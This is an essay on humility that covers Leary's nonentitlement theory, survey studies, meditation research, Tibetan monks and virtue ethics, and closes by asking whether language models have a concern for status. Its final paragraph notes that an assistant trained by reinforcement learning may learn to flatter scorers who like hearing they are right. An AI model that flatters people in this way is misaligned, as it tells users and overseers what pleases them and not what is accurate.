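In a hypo-egoic state, a person thinks little about herself and has little egotism. She attends to what is in front of her. Any thoughts she has about herself are concrete, such as where to put her foot next, rather than about what sort of person she is or what others think of her. People are often in this state while climbing a cliff. Some people are in it more than others, so psychologists also study it as a trait. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Leary lists humility, forgiveness and empathy among the phenomena that involve little egotism.

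Low self-focus can't be all there is to humility, since Pavel has it throughout a hearing without being humble. Many psychologists use a longer description from June Tangney, who wrote in 2000 that humble people see themselves accurately, admit their mistakes, are open to new ideas, keep their accomplishments in perspective, focus little on themselves, and appreciate the value of other people and things. Leary thinks this description is probably correct on average. But an arrogant person can see herself as accurately as a humble one, and a description of humble people doesn't explain what makes them humble.

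Leary argues that the best single indicator of whether a person is humble is nonentitlement, the belief that one's merits, however great, do not entitle one to special treatment as a person. A famous actor may know that he is exceptionally skilled and that his fans adore him. He is still humble if he doesn't think that people should therefore treat him differently in general.

The words "as a person" matter because people often deserve special treatment in the area where they excel. The best players should get more time on the field, and accomplished scientists may have a better claim to grants. Leary thinks accepting such treatment has nothing to do with humility. But an accomplished scientist lacks humility if she expects the pharmacist to serve her first.

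Leary and his student Chloe Banker call the trait *hypo-egoic* nonentitlement because they think it comes from a lack of self-preoccupation. People can also expect no special treatment because they underestimate their work or think badly of themselves, but Leary and Banker don't count these as the same trait. In an interview for PsyPost's *New psychology study identifies hypo-egoic nonentitlement as a central feature of humility* (2019), Leary said he considers the trait a virtue because people who think they deserve special treatment impose on others and take more than they give, while humble people treat everyone more as equals.

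### What people think they deserve and what they want

Nonentitlement is a belief about what other people owe us, while low concern for status is a weak desire for status. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. A novelist might long for the head waiter to recognise her and give her the table by the window, yet be sure she has no more right to it than anyone else and be embarrassed to ask. She is humble on Leary's theory but not on a low-concern theory. A retired general might be her opposite. He believes that younger officers ought to stand when he comes in, but hardly notices if they don't.

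The novelist seems to me less humble than Leary's theory implies, because she would be so pleased to get the table and so disappointed not to. The general is harder to judge, because his opinion is arrogant but has very little effect on his life.

Wood and Roberts (2023) can explain what is wrong in both cases. They describe complete humility as a purity of heart that excludes both the concerns and the "modes of self-understanding" belonging to the vices of pride. The general's opinion is a trace of arrogance, and the novelist's longing looks like vanity. Nonentitlement is the opposite of arrogance in particular, so someone could have it and still be vain, envious or domineering. An envious person, for example, may be painfully aware that nobody owes him his neighbour's success.

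Researchers can measure the belief and the desire separately. The HEXACO inventory, a widely used personality questionnaire, includes a factor called honesty-humility. According to *HEXACO traits, emotional intelligence, and mental health*, one of its four parts, greed avoidance, covers indifference to wealth and social status. Another, modesty, covers whether people see themselves as superior and deserving of special rights. The novelist might score high on modesty and low on greed avoidance.

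### Banker and Leary's two studies

Banker and Leary tested the nonentitlement theory on two groups of adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, 213 participants named the accomplishment or characteristic they were most proud of. Many chose a degree, a promotion, or being a good parent. Participants rated how positive their choice was, how positively others would see it, and how it compared with other people's. They then rated their agreement with five statements about what it meant for them, such as "People should give me special treatment because I have this characteristic or accomplishment".

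Banker and Leary measured humility with the Brief Humility Scale, on which people agree or disagree with statements like "I feel that I do not have very many weaknesses". Participants also completed questionnaires on narcissism and self-esteem. The table gives the correlation between each rating and the humility score, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

| Rating of the accomplishment or characteristic | Correlation with humility |
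|---|---|
| People should give me special treatment because of it | −.55 |
| People should treat me differently because of it | −.49 |
| People should like me more because of it | −.41 |
| People should respect me more because of it | −.36 |
| How much better it is than other people's | −.27 |
| It makes me a more special person | −.10 (not significant) |
| How positive I think it is | .09 (not significant) |
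| How positive others would think it is | .11 (not significant) |

When Banker and Leary entered all eight ratings into one analysis, only the statement about special treatment still predicted humility. Humble people were less narcissistic (−.61), but their self-esteem was about the same as other people's (−.06). Expecting special treatment predicted low humility even among people who were equally narcissistic, so narcissism alone doesn't explain the result.

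The second study had 206 participants, who each named five accomplishments or characteristics from a list of 12 categories. For each one, they rated how it compared with other people's and how much better others should treat them for having it. Banker and Leary added more measures of humility, including the modesty part of the HEXACO. Participants who expected better treatment again tended to be less humble, with correlations of −.55 on the Brief Humility Scale and −.52 on HEXACO modesty. Rating one's accomplishments or characteristics above other people's correlated only weakly with humility (−.18 and −.19), and this correlation vanished once Banker and Leary controlled for expected treatment.

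People who expected special treatment were more likely to see society as a competitive hierarchy (.46). This is some evidence that expecting special treatment and being concerned with rank occur together, though it doesn't show which comes first. In an exploratory analysis, humbler participants were less likely to name an athletic accomplishment, but with 12 categories to test, one such result could easily be due to chance.

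A correlation of −.55 is large for research on personality, but some of it may come from overlap between the questionnaires. One statement on the Brief Humility Scale is "I feel that I do not deserve more respect than other people", which is close to a definition of nonentitlement. Banker and Leary reply that if humility is nonentitlement, good humility scales should contain such statements, and that other researchers wrote these scales with other theories in mind. The second point is fair, but the first assumes what they are trying to prove, because a psychologist who thought humility was something else could call the same statements a flaw in the scales. Evidence that people who expect no special treatment also strike their friends and colleagues as humble would be more convincing.

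The questions also could not identify people who expect too little. In the second study, the lowest answer participants could give was that others should treat them "about the same" as if they did not have the accomplishment. Hill's Deferential Wife and Self-Deprecator would both give that answer, even though the Self-Deprecator thinks he deserves worse. The measure therefore fails to exclude people whose nonentitlement comes from a low opinion of themselves, as Banker and Leary's definition requires.

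### What the studies imply for theories of low self-opinion

In the first study, humble participants rated their accomplishments just as positively as other participants did, and in both studies they were only slightly less inclined to think their accomplishments better than other people's. Their self-esteem was no lower. This counts heavily against the old dictionary definition of humility as a low opinion of one's merits.

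This evidence counts less against Driver's view that modest people underestimate themselves. Nobody checked how good the accomplishments really were. If the humble participants had achieved more than the others, their equal ratings would be underestimates. Participants had also chosen the accomplishments they were proudest of, and their average rating in the first study was 5.33 out of 6, which left little room for humble people to differ.

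A belief theorist could also accept the results, since nonentitlement is itself a belief. Ben-Ze'ev, who defines modesty as knowing that everyone has equal moral worth, would expect modest people to rate their talents highly but claim no special treatment for them. Banker and Leary's results are therefore a reason to study what people infer from their merits rather than how highly they rate them. A study to decide between nonentitlement and low concern for status would have to measure both in the same people and test which better predicts how they behave when a rival does well.

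### Self-focus and concern for others

Tangney called low self-focus a "forgetting of the self". The Association for Psychological Science, quoting a New York Times column, reports Tangney's view that humble people can be "unselved", which is unrelated to low self-esteem. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer and the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright think self-forgetting is only half of humility, and that humble people are both "decentered" (not focused on themselves) and "devoted" (caring about others). Malouka (2025) explains in *Humility Predicts Eudaimonic Well-Being and Compassionate Action* that devotion takes more than attention, because people can attend closely to others to criticise them.

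The second half helps with the retired man who talks all evening about his roses. He claims no privileges, so he would score well on Banker and Leary's questions, but he takes no interest in his guests. It also helps with the severely depressed woman, who seeks no importance but may have no energy to care about anyone.

In *Be it ever so humble*, Wright, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2018) turned the theory into a questionnaire and found that people with high scores had more empathy. Banker and Leary gave the same questionnaire to their second group. Its total score correlated only .27 with the Brief Humility Scale and .22 with HEXACO modesty, and it did not correlate significantly with expecting special treatment. When they grouped all their measures by how they correlated, concern for others, feeling small in the universe and identifying with humanity fell into one group and the main humility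 scales into another. The correlation between the two groups was only .25.

Banker and Leary conclude that concern for others may accompany humility but isn't central to it. Wright and Nadelhoffer could answer that the other scales are too narrow, because they mostly detect the absence of arrogance. But some statements on their own scale, such as "I often feel in touch with Mother Nature", have little to do with humility as most people understand it. A humble person who dislikes the outdoors would have to disagree with that statement. *The Future of Evidence-Based Temperance Interventions* (2021) reports that about half of researchers consider it debatable whether humility includes an orientation towards others, while many think it requires a quiet ego.

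Newer research gives some support to both sides. In a 2025 study summarised in the Danielsen Institute's *New publication*, Peter Jankowski and colleagues reanalysed how two groups of religious people, one of 238 and one of 218, had answered some of the earliest humility questionnaires. In their data, the core of general humility was resisting the urge to see oneself as superior to others. Intellectual humility was distinct and centred on considering other points of view because one might be wrong. This fits the theories of Roberts and Wood and of Mason better than a theory based on attention. It also fits Tanesini's claim that people can be modest about their successes without accepting that they might be mistaken.

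David, Pellerin and Dambrun (2026), in *From traits to daily experiences*, studied attention and self-importance more directly, though they measured selflessness, not humility. They asked French adults about their thoughts and feelings that day, with 853 people in the first of three studies and 1,409 in the last. Self-focus and self-importance came out as separate factors. They use "self-importance" to mean how central people's own needs and desires are to them, which is broader than Roberts and Wood's term. Their questions about self-focus are largely about rumination and painful emotions, so they describe Clara, the interpreter who worries about her mistakes, much better than Simon, who listens to himself with ambition. These are good reasons not to treat a questionnaire about self-focus as a test of pride.

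Malouka asked people about their humility, well-being and compassion over a week. Humbler people reported more meaning and vitality in their lives, gave and received more compassion, and felt freer in giving it. But Malouka's humility questionnaire combines concern for others with low selfishness, so part of the link with compassion is unsurprising, and the results don't show what low self-focus contributes alone. Compassion did not explain why humbler people were doing better. Malouka also describes a 2019 study in which Tong and colleagues measured people's humility and well-being twice, six weeks apart. Humility at the start did not predict later changes in psychological well-being, but well-being at the start predicted later changes in humility, perhaps because people who are doing well find it easier to forget themselves.

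### Asking people how humble they are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's descriptions of themselves. Vain people who know that humility is attractive may claim to have it, and humble people may hesitate to call themselves humble. If both happen often enough, a high humility score could even indicate low humility.

The usual check is whether people with high scores also tend to give flattering answers about other things. Kruse, Chancellor and Lyubomirsky (2017), in *State humility*, developed the Brief Humility Scale with 2,622 adults in 25 samples and found no link between scores and this tendency. Banker and Leary found none either. These results suggest that people who exaggerate all their good qualities are not inflating the scores. But their check relied on statements like "No matter who I'm talking to, I'm always a good listener". Benjamin Franklin, who had learned to avoid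 sounding too sure of himself, would have known not to agree with that, so the check could miss people who have learned to seem humble.

Banker and Leary suggest asking people how others should treat them, without mentioning humility. People may answer this more honestly because the question doesn't invite them to praise themselves. But most adults know that demanding special treatment looks bad, and anyone who wants to hide that they want it can choose "about the same".

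Honest people can be wrong about themselves too. Callahan points out that prideful distractions may be unconscious. A man who has never had to wait may not realise that he expects special treatment until somebody makes him wait. Self-forgetfulness adds a further difficulty, because if it never occurred to Moore that he was eminent, he might have had little to report about how he dealt with his eminence. Banker and Leary's second study required people to spend about half an hour thinking about their accomplishments and personalities, which a self-forgetful person seldom does.

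Chancellor and Lyubomirsky, in *Humble Beginnings*, recommend combining people's self-reports with reports from several others who know them. Friends and colleagues would notice the man with the roses and probably Simon. They are less able to distinguish real humility from false modesty, which is meant to look like it, and they can't see what a person thinks about. A better test might record how people respond when they have something to lose, such as when a colleague gets credit for their work.

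Researchers also still measure different things under the name "humility." *The relationship between trust and humility* (2026), a systematic review, lists general, intellectual, cognitive and cultural humility among the types in use, and notes that some researchers consider humility a passing state and others a stable trait. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

### Yoga and meditation

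Many people take up yoga or meditation partly because they expect it to quiet the ego. Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, tested that expectation against a rival theory from social psychology. That theory holds that practising any skill, whether yoga, chess or cooking, makes it more central to how people see themselves, and that people tend to overrate themselves in whatever is central to them.

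Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks, comparing their answers after yoga with their answers when they had not practised. The students rated, among other things, their ability to focus mindfully on the exercises compared with that of the average person in their class. In a second experiment, the researchers followed 162 meditators for four weeks. Both groups rated themselves more favourably after practising, and the skills they practised mattered more to how they saw themselves. Practice also improved their well-being, apparently in part because they thought better of themselves.

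Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, repeated the experiments with 97 Canadian yoga students and 300 university students who took up meditation. Practice again increased self-enhancement, but it did not clearly make the skills more central to people's view of themselves. All the original conclusions held in the combined old and new data. *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, in FORRT's online record of replications, classes the result as mixed, which seems right for the explanation but too cautious for the main finding.

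Lumma and colleagues objected in 2020 that agreeing with some of the statements does not show egotism. Gebauer's team counted agreement with "I take a positive attitude toward myself" as self-enhancement, but many teachers of yoga and meditation want their students to accept themselves. A person might also agree with "I will be well known for the good deeds I will have done" while thinking mainly of the good deeds, though the words "well known" suggest a wish for admiration.

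The experiments are also weaker evidence about humility than about self-opinion, because in Banker and Leary's studies, people who thought their accomplishments were better than others' were only slightly less humble. A yoga student who comes to believe she is the most mindful person in the room may still expect no special treatment, and may not care how she ranks. But she has at least started comparing herself with others, and in the very practice she hoped would make her think about herself less.

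Most of these participants were Western students, and yoga in a city gym may have little in common with a monk's training. The Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self* says that people in the regions where Buddhist traditions began may practise differently, but that this is unlikely to change the result because people there self-enhance too.

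### Monks who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhist monks learn that there is no lasting self. If that belief made them less self-concerned, they should be less afraid of death and more generous with their own lives. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions by comparing Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

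The monastics clearly accepted, at least in words, the doctrine that there is no lasting self. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans rated their connection to their future selves at 78.7 on average, and the monastics rated theirs at 6.1. Every monastic rated their connection to the person they would be in five years at zero. Ninety-five per cent of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death.

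Yet the monastics were more afraid of losing the self than any other group. On a seven-point scale, their fear of the destruction of the self averaged 5.74, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars had said that a good Buddhist's answer would be about 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so doubt about it can't explain the result.

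In the test of generosity, participants imagined having a fatal disease and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months. They could take it or give it to a stranger, who might gain from a month to more than five years. Seventy-two per cent of the monastics kept the medicine even when the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with 34 per cent of Hindus, 26 per cent of American Christians and 31 per cent of nonreligious Americans.

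Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics were simply more honest, but see no good reason to think so. The monastics may also have believed that a monk's life does more good than a stranger's. If so, some of them were claiming extra months of life on the strength of their merits, and so had the sense of entitlement that Leary thinks incompatible with humility. The study can't confirm this, because the choice was imaginary and nobody asked the monastics for their reasons.

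Wanting to stay alive isn't pride, so Roberts and Wood could call a frightened monk humble. The study by Nichols and colleagues is more important as evidence about beliefs than about humility. They suspect that the monastics sincerely denied the self but, when they remembered their childhoods, still felt that they were the same people. They point to the autobiography of Milarepa, a Tibetan saint, who found his mother's bones, was overcome with grief, and described this as something that happened to him, not to a bundle of passing traits.

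Roberts and Wood similarly claim that a bully can agree that other people are not tools and still see them as tools when he is angry. If a belief as central to monastic life as the denial of the self can fail to reduce people's fears, the belief that one deserves nothing special might also fail to reduce the wish for special treatment. People like the novelist who longs for the table by the window would then be common.

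Buddhist philosophers anticipated the problem. They distinguish attachment to self acquired from mistaken doctrines, which argument can remove, from an innate attachment that only prolonged meditation can loosen. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. Nichols and colleagues therefore want the same questions put to people who have meditated for many years, which would test the Buddhist claim much more fairly than studying novice monks or yoga students.

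## Does humility require a pull toward self-importance to overcome?

Suppose a monk meditated for thirty years and lost the innate attachment to himself that Buddhist philosophers describe. When the abbot passes him over, he doesn't mind, because he has no desire to come first. Many people would call him perfectly humble. But if humility is a way of mastering pride, he no longer needs it, and perhaps no longer has it. The same question arises about anyone who never felt a pull toward self-importance, whether because of an unusual temperament or, for an AI system, an unusual origin.

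### The argument from temptation

The case for saying that humility requires a contrary pull has three premises:

1. Every virtue corrects a temptation or makes up for a lack of motivation.
2. Humility corrects the pull toward self-importance.
3. Someone who does not feel this pull has nothing to correct.

It seems to follow that someone who does not feel the pull cannot have the virtue of humility.

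The first premise comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot's essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains that she thought a virtue is a disposition of the will that benefits other people, and often the person who has it, and corrects a bad or dangerous human tendency. Courage is a virtue because fear makes people run away when they should stay, and temperance is a virtue because people want too much pleasure. Justice and charity make up for weak motivation, since people generally care less about the rights and welfare of others than about their own.

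Foot also thought that humility corrects a general tendency to think too highly of ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on modesty points out that she offered no evidence for this tendency, which may vary with culture, skill and temperament. A low-concern theorist would describe this tendency as a desire. The review by Anderson and colleagues gives good reason to think the desire for status is very widespread, though some people want status for reasons other than self-importance.

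Immanuel Kant is the most famous source for the idea that virtue involves struggle. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he described virtue as the strength with which people do their duty despite opposing inclinations. A being who could never feel tempted would have what he called a holy will and would not need virtue. Kant did not think human beings could be holy, but he considered holiness better than virtue, so he would not have thought less of such a being for lacking humility.

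People often credit Kant with the view that an action has moral worth only if the person had to fight a contrary inclination. Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, considers this a misreading. Kant says that we can be more confident that someone acted from duty when duty and inclination conflict. But a person can act from duty and enjoy it, and Kant even thinks we ought to learn to enjoy it. He therefore gives little support to the idea that humble actions must be unpleasant.

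Some writers on humility come closer to that idea, including Daniel Statman, who treats modesty as a matter of will power. In his view, gifted people know they are gifted and are tempted to behave arrogantly, and the modest ones resist. As Peterson reports, Statman does not count people as admirably humble if they are mediocre, know it and act accordingly.

Sinha (2012), in *Modernizing the Virtue of Humility*, holds that humility requires us to suppress our egos when they lead us to neglect other duties. Sinha develops the philosopher Hastings Rashdall's idea that true humility reflects love for one's neighbour. In Sinha's theory, humility has a private side, concerning duties to oneself, and a public side, concerning duties to others. A doctor who gives up a television appearance to see a patient would show the public side.

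The word "when" allows two interpretations of this theory. Humility could be the act of suppressing the ego, in which case people whose egos never cause trouble never perform it. It could also be a readiness to suppress the ego if it causes trouble, which those people might have all their lives.

Four volunteers on a mountain rescue team make the argument from temptation easier to test. After a dangerous rescue, the local newspaper gives all the credit to the team's leader. Nadia doesn't mind, although ten years ago she would have been furious. She used to be vain, saw that her vanity was hurting her friendships, and slowly trained herself out of it. Tomas minds very much. He writes the editor an angry letter, deletes it, and goes to congratulate the leader. Inge has never cared about credit, and as a child she ran races without asking who had won. Victor once cared as much as Tomas, but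 since a fall damaged the front of his brain he has taken no interest in credit and little in anything else.

The argument from temptation implies that only Tomas now has the virtue of humility. This is strange in Nadia's case, though it may seem fair to Inge and Victor, because it means Nadia was humble while she was fighting her vanity and stopped being humble once she overcame it. Kant would probably doubt that Nadia or even Inge is as free from temptation as she seems, and would expect both to need virtue after all.

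### Continence and virtue

Aristotle would have ranked Nadia above Tomas. He distinguished virtue from continence, the condition of someone who wants to do wrong but resists the desire. As *The continence of virtue* explains, he thought continence deserved praise, but he ranked virtue higher because in a virtuous person appetite and reason "speak with the same voice". Badly aimed desires are a flaw even in someone who never acts on them. Tomas does the right thing, but part of him still feels that the newspaper has robbed him of something important.

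Aristotle can accept Foot's claim that virtue is "about things that are difficult for men", because he thought the difficulty lay in becoming virtuous. The claim therefore need not favour Tomas, though it may seem to. Long compares virtuous people to an athlete who leaps hurdles effortlessly after years of training, which we miss if we watch only the race. Nadia deserves credit for what she did over those ten years, even though congratulating the leader now takes her no effort.

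Long also gives an example that makes it hard to see struggle as the ideal. He imagines constantly longing to kidnap people and torture them to death, and heroically resisting every time. If overcoming stronger temptations made people more virtuous, we should think better of him when we found out. Instead, we would be horrified. We might credit his self-control and agree that he didn't choose his urges, but we would not hold him up as a model.

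Inge has no history of struggle, so another of Long's arguments matters more for her. Someone who does the right thing without being tempted may still be the kind of person who would do it if tempted. Long finds this idea in the *Magna Moralia*, which may or may not be by Aristotle. It describes temperate people as continent in a hypothetical sense, because they would master bad appetites if they had them. We could likewise ask how Inge would behave if she began to want credit as badly as Tomas does.

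If she were tempted, whether she resisted would depend mostly on what else she cared about. If she loves the work and likes the leader, she would probably congratulate him anyway. If she has never cared about rank only because she has never cared about anything, she would have no reason to resist.

Thomas Aquinas held that Christ had every virtue and no inner temptation. In *Question 15. The defects of soul assumed by Christ*, from New Advent's online edition of the *Summa Theologiae*, he considers whether Christ had the *fomes*, or tinder, of sin, meaning an inclination of the appetites against reason. One objection holds that he must have, because a spirit shows its strength by beating its enemy and nobody wins a crown without a fight. Aquinas replies that resisting such desires shows some strength, but a spirit shows more when the flesh can no longer rebel. He adds that Christ won his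 crown by overcoming attacks from outside, from the world and the devil.

Aquinas classified humility as a kind of temperance, so the desires opposed to it should likewise weaken as the virtue becomes more perfect, and someone with perfect humility should have none. His point about outside attacks also applies to Inge's case. If a television company offered to make her the star of a series about the team, the offer would test her humility even if it didn't attract her.

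But Aquinas thought that Christ had bodily appetites for food, drink and sleep, as any human does, and that these appetites were reasonable. Christ is therefore an example of perfectly ordered desire, not of the absence of desire. On this model, a perfectly humble person would still want friendship, respect and good work, but would never want to be above anyone. Inge may well fit that description, but Victor does not.

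Wood and Roberts also treat complete freedom from the concern for self-importance as the ideal, so on their account a remaining pull can only make a person less humble. Writing alone for Big Questions Online, Wood says that humility can "detect and check the stirrings of pride", but that in its most mature form it has no contrary inclinations to overcome. He admits that philosophers who count the virtues differently could assign the checking to self-control instead. Whether it counts as humility or self-control, Tomas did something good when he deleted his letter, though a humbler man would not have needed to delete it.

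*The continence of virtue* is less hopeful about how far anyone gets. It argues that virtue is continence matured through practice, and that the work of keeping it up never ends. Its main example is a pair of neighbours who would both rather stay in bed on a Sunday than keep a promise to drive their mothers to a hospital. Both get up, but one is content to do his duty, while the other also wants to become someone who does such things gladly. Similarly, Tomas might go on deleting his angry letters year after year, or he might gradually lose the wish to write them.

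This is probably a truer picture of most humble people than Aristotle's. Even Nadia may feel a slight sting when she opens the newspaper. But if the second Tomas is trying to lose the wish, he must think he would be better off without it. His effort makes sense only if the goal is worth reaching, and it would be odd to deny that someone who had reached it was humble.

Long does think that virtuous people should feel some temptations. A brave rescuer should be afraid of a burning building, because fire is dangerous and her safety matters. Someone who has to tell families that soldiers have died should feel reluctant, and we would think badly of a person who enjoyed the job. In these cases the contrary pull is good because it reflects something true about the situation, but it does not earn anyone extra credit.

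Whether humble people should feel a pull toward self-importance therefore depends on whether that pull reflects anything true. If Roberts and Wood are right that nobody's worth rises or falls with their rank, the pull reflects nothing true, and losing it is no more regrettable than losing an unfounded fear. Someone who agreed with Aristotle that honour is the greatest external good would say that Inge is failing to notice a real loss.

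Even on Roberts and Wood's view, Inge should be annoyed if the newspaper's mistake costs the team donations, or if the leader lied to the reporter. She should be hurt if her teammates treat her with contempt, because everyone needs respect. She can react in these ways without wanting to be above anybody.

### Temptations that most people have

Foot accepted the first premise of the argument from temptation, but not its conclusion. She was writing about general human tendencies, and allowed that some individuals lack them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on her, people who find a virtue easy are in favourable circumstances, which counts neither for nor against their having it. So humility could be a virtue because most people want to be important, and Inge could have it even though she never wanted to be important.

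If this is what the first premise means, the argument fails. A virtue can correct a common temptation even if some people who have the virtue have never felt that temptation. A seat belt is a safety device because cars crash, even if the car it is in never does, but it has to be able to hold in a crash. Humility likewise has to be stable, though a person's character can be stable before anything has tested it. If Inge became a show-off when she first became famous, we would conclude that she had been unconcerned about status only because she didn't know what fame was like.

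Foot's reply implies that whether Inge's trait is a virtue depends on other people. Foot accepted this, writing that "everything is seen to depend on what human nature is like", and thought that benevolence counts as a virtue only because people tend to put their own good first. On this view, if everyone else came to have Inge's temperament, her humility would stop being a virtue even though she had not changed.

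Foot could answer that calling a trait a virtue partly means that people need to acquire it and might fail to. In a world full of Inges, nobody would praise humility or teach it to children, just as nobody now teaches children to breathe. This is a sensible account of why we have the word, and the common temptation toward self-importance explains why humility is rare and worth teaching, but neither explains why humility is good. People in that world would still be glad when their friends succeeded, and would still be right not to feel smaller because of it. If self-importance is a false value, it is good to be free of it however many other people are too.

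The theory also needs an accurate list of human tendencies. Foot admitted that the traditional list of virtues may focus too much on the pull of pleasure and overlook stranger tendencies, such as a wish to be put upon. Valerie Saiving had made a similar complaint about theologians who took men's pride to be the basic human failing. If many people are more inclined to self-effacement than to self-exaltation, we need a virtue to correct that tendency too. Humility would stay on the list. The Deferential Wife may find it easy not to look down on anyone and very hard to say what she wants, and she could still need both virtues.

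Foot's reply allows humility to count as a virtue in Inge because other human beings are prone to pride. It is least helpful for a creature whose whole species has never cared about rank. Anyone who wants to call such a creature humble has to explain what is good about its indifference without mentioning temptation.

### The intelligent lack

Victor is a problem for people who think humility is an absence, because he lacks what they say a humble person lacks, yet he does not seem humble. Roberts answers that the lack has to be "intelligent", meaning that the person must have a character and a life with at least roughly coherent projects or concerns, one of which directs her beyond herself. That concern need not be noble. Compassion would do, but so would a love of painting or antique cars, and Roberts's white supremacist also qualifies. Someone who lacks the vices of pride only because of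 damage to the prefrontal cortex does not qualify.

Roberts cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose book *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes a patient called Elliot. After surgeons removed a tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes, Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but could not organise a working day. He might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage, and he told Damasio about these losses without apparent distress. If a man like Elliot showed no vanity, its absence would be a small part of a much larger loss.

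Real injuries seldom remove vanity alone. Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron bar through his skull. His doctor reported that he became impatient and foul-mouthed and showed little deference to other people. Victor is a simplified case, but a useful one, because losing his pride is the only change in him.

Wood and Roberts's work helps to explain what Victor is missing. They argue that we need the right emotions to understand the value of things. A doctor might check a newborn's skin colour, breathing and reflexes and feel neither joy nor worry about the results. That doctor would know the facts but miss part of what they meant. Humble people are free of the misunderstandings that come with envy and vanity, but Wood and Roberts think this only removes an obstacle to wisdom. Victor is free of those misunderstandings, but he can't become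 much wiser while hardly anything seems to matter to him.

The intelligence condition also separates two kinds of unambitious people. Inge has no selfish ambition, but she wants to get injured climbers down alive and works hard at it. If she had never wanted to accomplish anything, and had joined the team only because a friend signed her up, she would be closer to Victor than to Nadia.

It is less clear whether the person's other concerns must cause their lack of concern for status. They do in Roberts's favourite examples: Barbara McClintock's research left her with little interest in fame, and John the Baptist was too pleased about the kingdom of God to mind losing his crowds. If humility requires this, Inge is not humble, because she was free of vanity before she ever saw the mountains she loves. Roberts could instead require only that the person have such concerns, whatever caused the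 lack.

Suppose that two years after the accident, Victor becomes interested in the team's search dogs. He trains them patiently and learns from handlers half his age. He is delighted when a dog he had given up on finds a missing child while working with another handler. He still doesn't care about credit, and the injury is still the reason. If humility depends on the cause of this indifference, Victor can't be humble as long as the injury is the cause. If the indifference only has to be part of a life with aims beyond oneself, he has become humble, although the indifference itself hasn't changed.

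The second answer seems better. Everyone's temperament, including Inge's, has physical causes they did not choose, so it would be arbitrary to accept a lucky set of genes and reject a lucky side effect of a fall. Victor's indifference was a problem at first because it extended to nearly everything, but it no longer does.

### The trait, the virtue and the credit

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three questions: whether a person has the trait, whether the trait is a virtue, and whether the person deserves credit for it. A woman who grew up in Lyon speaks excellent French but deserves no credit for it, while an Englishman who learned French at evening classes deserves a lot of credit even though he still makes mistakes. By the same reasoning, a person can be humble without ever having felt a pull toward self-importance, whether or not she deserves credit for it.

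The table gives each view's answer to whether the four volunteers have the virtue of humility. It leaves aside how much credit they deserve.

| View | Nadia (reformed) | Tomas (struggling) | Inge (never ambitious) | Victor (brain-injured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from temptation | Only while she still felt the pull | Yes | No | No |
| Sinha | Yes, if readiness to suppress the ego is enough | Yes | Yes, if readiness is enough | Doubtful |
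| Aristotle | Yes | Continent, not yet virtuous | Not until she has practical wisdom | No |
| Virtue as mature continence | Yes | At an early stage, if he is trying to change | Doubtful, since she has had nothing to practise on | No |
| Foot | Yes | Depends on why he finds it difficult | Yes | No, since his will is not directed at anything good |
| Roberts | Yes | Not yet | Yes, because she has aims beyond herself | Not until he has such aims |

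The argument from temptation is much stronger as an argument about credit than as one about what humility requires. Norvin Richards thinks great people have to resist constant praise. That is a good reason to admire them more if they stay humble, but not to think that people who need no self-restraint aren't humble. The same goes for Statman's view, since we praise Tomas for his will power, which Inge has never needed.

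How much credit Tomas deserves depends on why he finds it hard not to send the letter. Foot distinguished between difficulties that come from a person's circumstances and those that come from flaws in character. Poverty makes honesty harder, so a poor man who returns a lost wallet shows more honesty than a rich man who does the same. But a man who struggles not to pocket every wallet he sees, whether or not he needs the money, is less honest than most people.

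This distinction is harder to apply to humility, because praise tempts only people who already want to be important, whereas a poor man needs money whatever his character. But circumstances can strengthen the wish to be important. If Tomas grew up in a family that noticed him only when he won, he may, on Roberts's view, crave credit in place of the love and respect he missed. He would then deserve more praise for deleting the letter than a man from a loving home who just enjoys being first.

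Inge deserves little credit for not being vain, but she could earn some for how she handles that trait. Aristotle called an inborn tendency like hers natural virtue, and thought it could do harm without practical wisdom, as when a naturally bold person rushes into danger. When the team's leader retires, Inge is the best person to replace him. The job involves giving orders, talking to reporters and telling Tomas when he is wrong. She has never wanted to be in charge, so she would have to make herself apply for a job that Tomas would apply for the same afternoon.

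## Do language models have anything like a concern for status?

Inge is invented, but a chatbot might really have no wish for credit. It might also have picked up that wish from the human writing it was trained on. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Since late 2025, researchers have given these models envy questionnaires, point games, job titles and imaginary shopping money, and have watched how they behave on a social network of their own.

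### How training could leave traces of status

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages, the first of which is training a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. To predict job applications, family quarrels and letters to bishops well, the model has to learn how people boast, envy and defer. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, points out that this writing is full of differences in rank, and that models trained on it already reproduce other human habits, such as trying harder to avoid losses than to make gains.

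After this stage, a model can continue anybody's text. It can write a vain duke's speeches as easily as his gardener's, so it would be odd to attribute either one's concerns to the model.

In the second stage, developers turn the model into an assistant. They first train it on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's own answers and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often an automatic grader, such as a program that checks whether code works. The assistant will boast less if scorers dislike boasting, and it may learn to flatter them if they like hearing that they are right.

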